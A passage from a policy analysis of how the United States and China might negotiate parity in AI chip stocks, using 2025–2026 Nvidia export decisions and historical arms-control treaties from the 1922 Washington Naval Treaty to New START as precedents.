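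This benefit disappears if the rival is patient. A government that planned to cheat would comply fully through the first five steps and break the agreement after the last delivery, when it was strongest. Small steps therefore protect the leader much better from an impulsive or divided rival than from one with a long-term plan. Against a patient rival, the leader needs a penalty that still works at parity, such as the power to switch chips off.

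The lagging state can offer something of value first by declaring its chips and admitting inspectors, which leveling down requires before it can begin anyway. This is a significant concession for China, because it can't take back the locations of its data centers once it has disclosed them. If the agreement failed the next day, the United States would have gained intelligence without giving up any chips.

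A sensible order would match that risk with steps by the leader that it can still reverse, and leave the irreversible ones until last:

| Step | Leveling down | Leveling up | Can the leader undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Talks on safety and shared research | The same | It can stop the talks |
| 2 | Both states declare chips and admit inspectors | The same | Neither state can take information back |
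| 3 | The leader stops adding chips | Both agree on a ceiling, and the leader stops at it | Yes, by buying again |
| 4 | The leader seals surplus chips | The leader rents chips to the lagging state | Yes, within days or months |
| 5 | The leader destroys some sealed chips | The leader sells chips that need codes | No for destroyed chips, yes for sold ones |
| 6 | The leader destroys the rest | The leader sells chips without codes | No |

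The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the two governments begin by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research. Such talks would do little to test either side's commitment, because neither risks much by taking part, but the governments could use them to settle what a later agreement should forbid.

The drawback of the reversible steps for Beijing is that Washington could unseal its own chips or cut off access to the ones it rents out. Disagreement over which step should come first helped defeat the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which the United States would have given up its atomic bombs only after international controls were in place.

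One advantage of leveling up is that it can stop safely at step 5, before the leader sells chips it can't switch off. If leveling down stops at step 4, the leader has given up very little, and China is unlikely to see the result as parity.

### What American chip sales to China show

The United States has been willing to sell China advanced chips without any agreement on AI in return. In August 2025, the Trump administration let Nvidia and another chip maker, AMD, resume some sales to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that the president first asked for 20%.

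In December 2025, Trump went further and approved sales of Nvidia's H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. AI Frontiers reports that it has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C. Rush Doshi, a former White House official quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, warned that exporting American hardware could be "possibly decisive in the AI race."

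Under rules the administration issued in January 2026, officials would review each application separately, and Chinese customers could buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sold in the United States. AI Frontiers estimates that this could allow 2 million sales, which would roughly double China's stock. In the worked example, doubling the lagging state's stock would cut its breakout time from 145 days to 72. If the government applied the same rule to every new generation of chips, the ratio of the American stock to the Chinese stock could approach 2 to 1 as older chips wore out.

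Far fewer chips arrived. In July, the American official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology.

In August, China began approving imports case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Washington had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each approved company, but that Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 each. About 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong in November pending Beijing's permission, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

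Nvidia's licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25. At $25,000 a chip, that is about 96,000 H200s, which would shorten the lagging state's breakout time in the worked example by only about a week. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would cut that time to about 107 days if China let them in.

These decisions are evidence of what each government wants when it has to choose. Washington was willing to accept a smaller lead in return for money and a larger share of the Chinese market. It also gave up bargaining leverage, since a negotiator might have exchanged the chips for inspections. A quarter of Nvidia's $2.4 billion is $600 million, which is a very low price for that leverage.

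Chip sales to China are limited evidence that the leading state would accept parity. Supporters of the sales, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that they keep China dependent on American technology and so preserve American influence. A government that sees the sales as a way to stay ahead might still reject parity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the repeated loosening of American controls and notes that the two countries have not yet reached the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

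China's government turned away chips that Chinese companies wanted, which suggests that it would rather build up through domestic factories than through purchases it can't rely on. This preference would weaken Goldstein and Salib's threat if it covered only legal sales. The threat would be much stronger if it covered rented chips, which Chinese companies depend on heavily.

Washington has since moved in the other direction. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule that closes a gap that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in foreign data centers. The rule also requires licenses for exports to five countries with a high risk of smuggling. Rhodium Group calls it the biggest tightening of technology controls in Trump's second term. It followed the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections.

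Huang resigned, and his temporary replacement, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed chips to China, but gave no reason. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) notes that the company also left those sales out of its forecast. Nvidia's board brought Huang back on November 23 after Trump pressed for it, according to *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026). It is unclear whether shipments have resumed. At a Senate hearing on December 3, both the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat accused Nvidia of endangering national security through its dealings (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

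Beijing has objected to the new rule but has not yet retaliated. On November 24 it extended its pause on restricting mineral exports to the United States. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told The Straits Times that China was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted. Within a year, Washington had approved large chip sales and then closed off much of China's rented supply. If China had given up its own factories in return for American chips, it would have had good reason to regret it.

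## Arms agreements that let the weaker side build up

Leveling up would require Washington to sign an agreement that lets a rival build up, a choice other governments have faced. Britain twice offered Germany room to rearm in the 1930s. The United States agreed on equal ceilings with the Soviet Union in the 1970s and with Russia in 2010, and the peace settlement in Bosnia let one army import tanks while its neighbors scrapped theirs. Most of the weaker parties used less of what they were allowed than their rivals feared.

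### The MacDonald Plan of 1933

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned German tanks, military aircraft and submarines. In April 1932, Chancellor Heinrich Brüning proposed doubling the army to 200,000 and offered to continue doing without offensive weapons if other countries gave them up too.

The British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, used the same figure in March 1933 in a draft treaty for the disarmament conference in Geneva. It would have limited the average daily strength of each continental army, including these:

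| Country | Soldiers at home | Soldiers including overseas |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| France | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Italy | 200,000 | 250,000 |
| Poland | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Czechoslovakia | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Belgium | 60,000 | 75,000 |

The plan would have doubled Germany's army and cut France's home army to the same size. It combined the two routes to parity, as the common ceiling of 5 million H100e does in the worked example. But France could have kept another 200,000 soldiers overseas, so the two armies would have been equal only while those soldiers stayed there.

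Neither side liked the plan. *Arms Proposals*, a news report from that month in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, reports that the German press received it coolly. German newspapers objected that other countries could have tanks and military aircraft while Germany could not, and they counted 775,000 men in the combined armies of France, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Belgium. Critics in Paris complained that the plan had no penalties for violators.

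In May, the German delegate, Rudolf Nadolny, submitted amendments. His French counterpart, René Massigli, replied that if these were Germany's last word, there was no hope of any agreement, according to Papers Past's *Franco-German Disagreement*. In June, the conference still accepted the British draft as a basis for a treaty. Papers Past's *Disarmament Plans* reports that by then the French prime minister, Édouard Daladier, was insisting on automatic international inspection and a trial period of three or four years before any serious cuts. Hitler, who had come to power in January, took Germany out of the conference in October.

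France wanted years of proof before it disarmed, while Germany wanted equality at once. French caution was sensible, because Germany was already rearming in secret, but a trial period meant several more years of inferiority for a German government that had promised to end it. A long trial period for chips would put Beijing in much the same position, which is a good reason to let the lagging state gain something early, such as rented chips, while inspectors are still proving themselves.

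### The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935

Britain's next offer covered only the navy and required no cuts. The Treaty of Versailles had left Germany six old battleships, six light cruisers and some smaller vessels. Germany could have no submarines and nothing larger than a 10,000-ton cruiser, according to RGS History's *Britain, France, the Germans, Continental Wars and the Perils of Diplomacy* (2015). By 1935, Hitler was openly ignoring the treaty's military terms.

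Britain and Germany exchanged notes on June 18. The terms appear in the Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935):

- The German fleet's total tonnage would never exceed 35% of the British Commonwealth's.
- Germany could build submarines up to 45% of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage. It could go up to 100% after giving notice and holding a "friendly discussion", as long as its whole fleet stayed within the 35%.
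- Germany would keep to the 35% whatever other countries built, but could ask Britain to review the situation if their building was abnormal.

RGS History accurately calls this a "limitation of expansion agreement". According to a press report in Papers Past, British officials declared it highly satisfactory to the Empire and said it would stand whatever other powers thought of it.

The agreement is closer to Representative Moolenaar's proposed ratio for chips than to a ceiling. It set no maximum for either fleet, and every 100 tons Britain added entitled Germany to another 35. It also protected only Britain's lead. France had no say in the ratio, although a larger German fleet threatened France too. American allies could object on the same grounds to a bilateral deal that let China build up.

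The notes did not provide for inspections. A second agreement in 1937 required the two governments to exchange information about their ships, but Germany deliberately understated the size of its new battleship *Bismarck*, declaring 35,000 tons when the real figure was more than 41,000.

Germany built quickly but never reached 35% of British tonnage. It claimed its right to submarine parity in December 1938, and in early 1939 Hitler ordered Plan Z, a program for ten battleships and four aircraft carriers to challenge British naval power by 1948. When Germany began the war that September, it had 57 submarines and had done almost no work on the Plan Z ships.

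Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939. The German Government argued in a memorandum that Britain now treated war with Germany as a central problem of its foreign policy, and that this "encirclement policy" had removed the agreement's basis. The *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum* correctly pointed out that the agreement was permanent and that its terms covered how to change it, but this was of no practical use.

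Germany's fleet never reached the 35% limit. For four years Germany could build as fast as its shipyards allowed and still comply, and Hitler abandoned the limit shortly after ordering a much larger fleet. If a lagging state complies while it is still far below its ceiling, that is similarly weak evidence that it will stop when it gets there.

### Vladivostok and SALT II

The first American-Soviet agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, in 1972, froze a Soviet lead in missile launchers for five years. The United States accepted this partly because it had more bombers and was well ahead with MIRVs, sets of warheads that one missile carries and aims at separate targets. When the two governments began discussing an agreement lasting until 1985, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger decided that he could accept the inequality for five years but not for fifteen.

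President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, met near Vladivostok in November 1974 and agreed on equal ceilings. Each side could have up to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, and could put multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) on up to 1,320 of its missiles. Ford and Kissinger explained the deal in news conferences printed in *The Department of State Bulletin* (1974). The Soviet Union was already above the 2,400 ceiling, and the United States was slightly below it.

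Kissinger cited breakout to explain why the agreement had to last ten years. In July 1974, the two sides had been working on a deal that would expire in 1979, just when a new American submarine and bomber and the Soviet MIRV program would be ready for large-scale deployment. Each government would have spent the whole period preparing for the limits to end, so that "the breakout considerations would almost dominate the agreement itself." With a ten-year term, neither side had to plan around an early deadline.

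A short agreement on chips would have the same problem. A state that expected the ceiling to expire in three years would have a strong reason to spend those years building factories.

The negotiators took until June 1979 to turn the Vladivostok deal into a treaty, known as SALT II. It kept the first ceiling of 2,400 and lowered it to 2,250 by the end of 1981. When they signed, both governments declared what they had, in figures published by the Federation of American Scientists (1979):

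| June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| Position under the ceiling of 2,400 | 117 below | 104 above |
| Position under the ceiling of 2,250 | 33 above | 254 above |
| Missile launchers with MIRVs | 1,046 | 752 |

The United States, which had fewer launchers, could have added 117 for a short time, but both sides would have had to cut to reach the second ceiling. SALT II left more room for growth in MIRVs. It allowed each side 1,200 launchers for missiles with MIRVs, so the Soviet Union, which was behind in this category, could have added 448 and the United States 154.

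Each side could use satellites to count the other's launchers and bombers without permission, and Kissinger expected no serious difficulty in verifying the totals. He was less sure about MIRVs, because a missile with several warheads can look like a missile with one. SALT II therefore counted every missile of a type that its owner had tested with MIRVs as MIRVed, whatever it carried. A chip agreement could similarly count every chip capable of training a forbidden model, including those being used to serve customers.

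The treaty never came into force. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* recounts that President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay its vote, days after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Both governments said they would respect the limits anyway. In May 1986, President Ronald Reagan said that the Soviet Union had broken that commitment and that the United States would no longer base its forces on SALT limits. In the same statement, reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), he added that he expected no appreciable growth in the number of American strategic weapons.

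### The Florence agreement and Train and Equip

Bosnia is the clearest case of one side building up while another cut its weapons. When war began there in 1992, the Bosnian Serbs took over most of the old Yugoslav army's heavy weapons. Their opponents, the Bosniacs (Bosnian Muslims) and Bosnian Croats, had hardly any. By the end of 1995 the Serbs were losing ground, but they still had far more tanks than the Federation that the Bosniacs and Croats had formed.

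The Office of the High Representative's *Agreement on Regional Stabilization* sets out the Dayton peace settlement's formula for heavy weapons. Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, could keep 75% of its declared holdings. Croatia and Bosnia could each have 30% of that figure. Within Bosnia, the Federation would get two-thirds of the allowance and the Bosnian Serb Republika Srpska one-third. The parties signed an agreement along these lines in Florence in June 1996 and borrowed most of its definitions from the CFE treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

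The holdings below are outside estimates for 1995, because the parties never published their declarations. They come from the Arms Control Association's *Parties Complete Weapons Reductions Under Balkan Arms Control Accord*:

| | Federation, 1995 | Federation ceiling | Republika Srpska, 1995 | Republika Srpska ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 135 | 273 | 330 | 137 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 80 | 227 | 400 | 113 |
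| Artillery | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 500 |
| Combat aircraft | 0 | 41 | 40 | 21 |
| Attack helicopters | 12 | 14 | 30 | 7 |

The Federation could double its tanks while Republika Srpska gave up more than half of its own. Croatia could also add a few arms in some categories. Its foreign minister, Mate Granić, told the news agency Hina that the agreement allowed his country to update its arms up to certain limits without having to disarm.

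#### Counting what nobody had counted

The parties eliminated 6,580 heavy weapons by the end of October 1997, according to the International Crisis Group's *A Peace or Just a Ceasefire*. The Federation disposed of 2,219 artillery pieces, about 700 more than outside analysts had thought it owned. An official of the OSCE, the European security organization that supervised the process, said that at the end of the war "nobody knew what they had."

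Republika Srpska cheated at first. The rules exempted weapons converted to civilian use or put in museums, and Republika Srpska assigned an improbable number to museums, bulldozing and snow-plowing. It also left weapons out of its declaration. In May 1997, The Spokesman-Review reported that American officials accused the Bosnian Serbs of hiding about 2,000 vehicles, guns and other arms.

Foreign pressure fixed much of this. NATO had troops in Bosnia, and Republika Srpska needed their permission to hold exercises or take equipment out of storage. It admitted to about 850 undeclared weapons when threatened with a special audit of every storage site. Officials conceded to the International Crisis Group that another 100 or even 500 might still be hidden, but thought them too few and too badly maintained to matter.

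#### Arming the weaker side

While its neighbors were cutting their arsenals, the Federation received new weapons through an American program called Train and Equip. President Bill Clinton said the program would create a military balance, so that no party would want to restart the war after NATO left. According to the American Forces Press Service's *U.S. to Help Train, Equip Bosnia* (1996), he first required the Bosnian government to remove foreign fighters and end its intelligence cooperation with Iran, and the Federation to pass a law merging its Bosniac and Croat armies.

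The United States gave equipment worth about $100 million, including 45 tanks, 80 armored personnel carriers and 116 large howitzers. The United Arab Emirates sent another 42 tanks and 44 armored vehicles. These deliveries, added to the 1995 estimates, would bring the Federation to 222 tanks and 204 armored vehicles, below its ceilings of 273 and 227.

The Federation was already over its artillery limit, however, so it scrapped old guns while it received better ones. Critics quoted by the Arms Control Association saw this as the agreement's basic flaw, because any party could import newer weapons or improve its soldiers' skills as long as it stayed within its numerical limits.

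European governments with troops in Bosnia doubted that more weapons would bring stability so soon after a war. The International Crisis Group shared some of that worry, because it thought the Bosniacs might attack Serb territory if NATO left and the program might give them the means. The program's American director, James Pardew, answered that the Federation would have no air force and could not supply an offensive for more than two or three days.

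The program also made the Bosnian Serbs less cooperative. Observers thought Republika Srpska was slow to disarm partly because it was alarmed by what the Federation was receiving. A buildup that starts before the stronger side has finished its cuts can therefore slow those cuts.

#### Nearly thirty years of inspections

The Florence agreement has outlasted most of the Cold War agreements it was modelled on. Djokic (2025), in *Subregional Arms Control and Conflict Prevention in the Western Balkans*, reports that it was still working in January 2025 and that inspectors carried out at least 817 inspections between 1997 and 2023. An inspecting party can choose any declared site and keep its choice secret until its team has arrived in the country. The host can refuse a visit only if the site is undeclared. Yugoslavia suspended its participation when NATO bombed it in 1999, but later resumed it.

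All the parties now hold far fewer weapons than the agreement allows, though Djokic cautions that small military budgets could explain this as well as the agreement does. It is also unclear whether the agreement explains the long peace. Foreign troops stayed in Bosnia for many years, and the two Bosnian armies merged in the mid-2000s, so nobody found out whether the balance between them would have prevented a war by itself.

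Over time, the definitions have worked less well than the inspections. Serbia has bought armed drones, and the parties have not agreed whether these count as combat aircraft. The agreement also exempts most police equipment, and some police forces in Bosnia have been buying armored vehicles. Negotiators of a chip agreement should expect similar arguments over new kinds of processor within a few years.

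### New START

The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, set equal limits that both had to meet by February 2018. The first official data showed that Russia was already below two of the three, as Collina (2011), in *It's Official*, noted. The totals that include launchers not in active use come from *Some New START data released* (2011):

| | Limit | Russia, February 2011 | United States, February 2011 |
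|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missile launchers and bombers | 700 | 521 | 882 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,537 | 1,800 |
| All launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 865 | 1,124 |

The United States had to take 182 launchers and bombers out of service, while Russia could have added 179. But the warhead limit allowed Russia only 13 more warheads, so most of the extra launchers would have been useful only if it moved warheads onto them from its existing ones.

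Russia hardly used its allowance to build up. In September 2011 it had 516 deployed launchers and bombers, five fewer than at the start, according to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2011). Several years later it was back at 521, while the United States still had 220 more. In February 2018, when both governments declared that they had met the limits, Russia had 527 and the United States had 652.

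Russia's warhead count rose for a time, reaching 1,566 in September 2011, slightly above a limit that did not yet apply. Kristensen (2011), in *New START Data*, complained that the public figures were too limited to explain the change and were increasing uncertainty. When the count rose again later, an American newspaper reported a Russian buildup, but the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Data Shows Russian Increases and US Decreases* explains that the total was fluctuating as Russia replaced Soviet-era missiles with new ones. A lagging state that replaced its old chips could cause similar alarm, and inspectors should publish enough detail to prevent it.

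The two governments checked each other through data exchanges twice a year and up to 18 inspections a year on each side. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic. In 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The extension expired in February 2026.

### Do ceilings become targets?

Critics say that high ceilings license an arms race because each side feels entitled, or even obliged, to build up to the limit. When Ford announced the Vladivostok numbers, a reporter told him that the deal allowed the nuclear buildup to continue. Ford replied, "This does not permit an agreed buildup." He argued that the ceilings were well below the forces both sides would otherwise have had within ten years.

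A few minutes later Ford gave the critics their best evidence, showing that he, at least, saw the ceiling partly as a target. Asked whether he would stay below the ceiling or try to reach it, he said he would stay below it, "but we do have an obligation to stay up to that ceiling." He added that his next budget would aim at that level. He expected spending on strategic weapons to stay at roughly $18 billion a year, plus inflation, until the two sides negotiated something lower.

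What the weaker parties did with their room is more reassuring:

| Agreement | Who could grow | Room at the start | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval agreement | Germany | Up to 35% of British tonnage | It grew fast but did not reach the limit |
| SALT II, all launchers and bombers | United States | 117 | It did not fill the room |
| SALT II, launchers with MIRVs | Soviet Union | 448 | It kept building, and reached one sublimit |
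| Florence agreement | Federation | About 138 tanks | It received at least 87 |
| New START, deployed launchers and bombers | Russia | 179 | It had added six by 2018 |

Both sides of the argument can cite the Soviet MIRV figures. Kissinger said in 1974 that the Soviet Union had not yet begun to deploy any MIRVs. By June 1979 it had 608 land-based launchers with MIRVs, an average of about 11 a month since Vladivostok. SALT II set a separate limit of 820 for these launchers. At that pace the Soviet Union would have passed the limit in early 1981, but it stopped at 818.

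The Soviet Union stopped two launchers short of the limit, even though its production lines were still running and the treaty was never in force. A critic would say that it treated the limit as a quota, but the limit seems somewhat more likely to have restrained the buildup than to have encouraged it. The critic would need to show that Moscow would have stopped earlier without a limit, and there is little sign of that. It is possible, though, that Soviet planners wanted about 800 launchers all along.

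Ford's claim that the ceilings prevented a larger race is hard to test for the same reason. He and Kissinger were defending their own agreement, and they compared it with forecasts of what the Soviet Union might build. Reagan's 1986 statement counts slightly against them, because if the United States could drop the limits and still expect no appreciable growth in numbers, the limits were no longer holding the American side back much.

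Ceilings were much worse at limiting what they did not count. The Vladivostok accord limited missiles but not the number of warheads on each, and Ford openly described the freedom to build larger missiles with more warheads as a benefit. The Federation acquired better guns while staying within its artillery limit. Under a chip ceiling measured in H100e, a state could similarly buy chips with more memory, which run more AI agents without adding to the count.

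A ceiling can therefore become a target, but that depends on which state is below it. Russia after 2011 and the Balkan states had little money and no urgent reason to use their full allowances. China has both money and plans for far more computing power, so anyone negotiating a ceiling of 10 million H100e should assume that China will reach it.

### What made the buildup tolerable

None of these agreements brought a clearly weaker party to equality by letting it build up. The MacDonald Plan would have done so for the German and French home armies, but it never took effect. The naval agreement allowed Germany parity only in submarines. SALT II permitted equality between two forces that were already within 10% of each other in launchers and bombers, after a long Soviet buildup that no agreement had controlled. Under New START, deployed warheads became nearly equal, at 1,350 for the United States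 and 1,444 for Russia in February 2018, but mostly because the United States had cut 450.

The Florence agreement went beyond parity inside Bosnia by allowing the Federation twice as many weapons as Republika Srpska. But it preserved a Serb advantage across the region, allowing Yugoslavia and Republika Srpska a combined 1,162 tanks, against 683 for Croatia and the Federation.

The stronger side usually accepted a buildup because it kept an advantage elsewhere. Britain would still have had almost three times Germany's tonnage, and it expected Germany to rearm with or without its consent. At Vladivostok, the Soviet Union dropped its demand to count American aircraft based in Europe, and the United States let the Soviets keep their larger missiles. Under New START, the United States could tolerate Russia's extra launchers because the warhead limit left Russia few warheads to put on them.

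Republika Srpska had no such consolation and accepted its cuts under pressure. It had been losing the war, and foreign troops controlled its exercises and weapons stores. No outside power could put the United States in that position, so Washington would have to agree to a Chinese buildup voluntarily. The precedents suggest that it would agree most readily if it kept an advantage the ceiling did not count, such as better models or larger chip factories. Beijing would notice these advantages and might demand limits on them before accepting equal chip stocks as equality.

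## Arms agreements that cut the stronger side

Under three major twentieth-century arms treaties, the side with more weapons, or more being built, destroyed more than its rival. The United States did this under a 1922 treaty, and the Soviet Union did it under treaties of 1987 and 1990. Leveling down would require the United States to do something similar. Two proposals for deep cuts, an American one in 1946 and a Chinese one in 2020, produced no agreement.

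### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

In 1916, the US Congress approved ten battleships and six battlecruisers, which could have given the country the strongest fleet in the world. Fifteen of them were still unfinished in November 1921, when Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to scrap all fifteen. He said the country had already spent more than $330 million on them.

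The resulting treaty covered capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The tonnage limits below come from the official text in the British treaty archive, FCDO (1924), and the numbers of ships from *Washington Naval Treaty*, an encyclopedia article:

| | Tonnage limit | Ships to scrap, existing or planned |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 30 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 23 |
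| Japan | 315,000 | 17 |

The American total overstates the sacrifice. The treaty's list, in a copy from the National Library of New Zealand, includes fifteen ships that were already 13 to 20 years old. Thirteen others were unfinished hulls, two of which the navy turned into aircraft carriers. The last two were battleships, somewhat newer than the first fifteen ships, that the navy gave up when it finished their replacements.

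The agreement still allowed a few new ships. The United States completed two battleships from the 1916 program, Britain built two, and Japan kept one it had just finished. Otherwise, the countries agreed to build no capital ships for ten years and to limit any later ones to 35,000 tons.

In return, the United States got parity with Britain, a 10 to 6 advantage over Japan and an end to the British-Japanese alliance, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. It also escaped a building race it could not afford. Congress was reluctant to pay for the rest of the program, so part of the lead that Hughes traded away might never have existed. Japan accepted its lower limit in exchange for an American and British promise not to turn their Pacific islands into naval bases against it, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

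The Washington treaty had no inspectors. Governments reported their new ships to each other, and foreign observers could watch a battleship being built for years. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930 and reproduced by NavWeaps, extended the ban on new capital ships to 1936 and required more scrapping. The limits on capital ships held until Japan left at the end of 1936, but competition moved to cruisers, whose numbers the Washington treaty did not limit. Once free of the treaties, Japan built two battleships of nearly twice the old maximum size and concealed how large they were.

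This is the most encouraging precedent for leveling down, because the United States was rich enough to outbuild everyone and chose not to. But it accepted parity with Britain, a friendly country, and kept a lead over Japan, the navy it expected to fight. It also gave up mostly future strength. The nearest equivalent for chips would be canceling orders and half-built data centers, which would leave the current gap with China unchanged.

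### The INF Treaty

In the 1970s, the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile that could reach any city in Western Europe. The United States had no comparable missiles there. In 1979, its NATO allies agreed to accept new American missiles while Washington tried to negotiate limits with Moscow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Talks began in October 1981, and Washington soon proposed that neither side have any such missiles. The Soviet Union refused to give up hundreds of missiles it had already deployed in return for American ones that had not yet arrived.

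According to NTI, an American nuclear security nonprofit, the Soviet Union left the talks in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived, and agreed in January 1985 to resume them. In December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty banning all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

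The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and in return the United States eliminated missiles that could hit Soviet territory within minutes. The Soviet Union gave up little capability, because its intercontinental missiles could still reach Western Europe and the treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft.

In these agreements, the stronger side agreed to cut only after the weaker side had built up. If that pattern held for chips, Washington would be unlikely to consider cutting its own until China could credibly threaten to match US capacity, and by then China's own chip industry would have closed much of the gap.

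Inspection was far more thorough than in 1922. The Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* lists five types of on-site inspection. Inspectors from each side watched the other destroy its missiles. The American eliminations began in Texas in September 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The shorter-range missiles were gone by October 1989, a month early. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (2019) records that the Soviet Union eliminated the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991, just before the final deadline.

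Each side also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. In *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (2012), Lifflander describes how thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah and examined every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile. American inspectors at Votkinsk, near the Urals, had a harder job because the factory still made a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. They eventually used an X-ray machine to tell the two missiles apart. Inspectors at chip factories would face a similar problem, since the same production lines would still make permitted chips.

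The treaty also let each side remove the nuclear material and guidance equipment before destroying a missile. A chip agreement that copied this rule would let owners salvage high-bandwidth memory, the part that China finds hardest to make.

The United States accused Russia in 2014 of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile and withdrew in August 2019. It had also complained that China, which had never signed, could build as many of these missiles as it liked.

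### The CFE Treaty

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) set equal limits on the weapons that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could have between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each alliance could have 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armored combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters, according to NTI. When 22 countries signed the treaty in November 1990, the Warsaw Pact had far more weapons than NATO. It would have to destroy over 34,600 of them, according to an estimate reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, while NATO's forces changed little.

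This treaty is the closest match to leveling down, because the stronger side had to come down to a common ceiling. But the treaty itself gave the Soviet Union little in return beyond a legal limit on NATO and a system for inspecting it. Gorbachev had already announced large cuts in 1988 to save money, and by 1990 the communist governments in Eastern Europe had fallen. According to the reference article *CFE Treaty*, such one-sided cuts would have been inconceivable if the Cold War had not been nearly over. The treaty is therefore weak evidence about what a confident leader would accept.

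Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of heavy weapons east of the Urals, where the ceilings didn't apply. American companies could similarly ship chips to data centers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, unless the ceiling also covered chips abroad.

Inspectors from former Warsaw Pact countries soon joined NATO teams. Between 1993 and June 1994, 83 such multinational teams carried out inspections in Eastern Europe, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A German general recalled that the host countries at first struggled to understand why the guest inspectors had come. Within about three years of ratification, the parties had eliminated some 50,000 weapons and withdrawn 15,000 more, according to the reference article *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty*.

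The treaty fixed a balance between two alliances, which became a weakness when one of them dissolved in 1991. Several of its members later joined NATO, so the ceilings no longer kept the two sides equal. The parties negotiated a revision in 1999, but it never came into force. Russia stopped complying in 2007 and left in 2023. An equal ceiling for the United States and China could become outdated in the same way if American allies built up large chip stocks of their own.

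### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work and license and inspect the rest. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, countries would stop making bombs and destroy the existing ones once the authority was in place. Under the proposal, no country could veto its own punishment.

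Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban first and controls later. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy every finished and unfinished bomb within three months, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021), a Russian account sympathetic to Moscow.

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. If the controls then failed, it would have lost years of work on its own bomb. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have disarmed with no way to check whether anyone else was building a bomb.

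Even after disarming, the United States would have known how to make more bombs. If the leading state cut its chips to the lagging state's level, its chip factories would give it a similar advantage, so Beijing has reason to doubt that the two sides would really be equal.

A better order of steps might not have saved the plan. Documents from Stalin's files show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN commission voted for the American plan in December 1946 and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

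### China's offer to talk if America came down to its level

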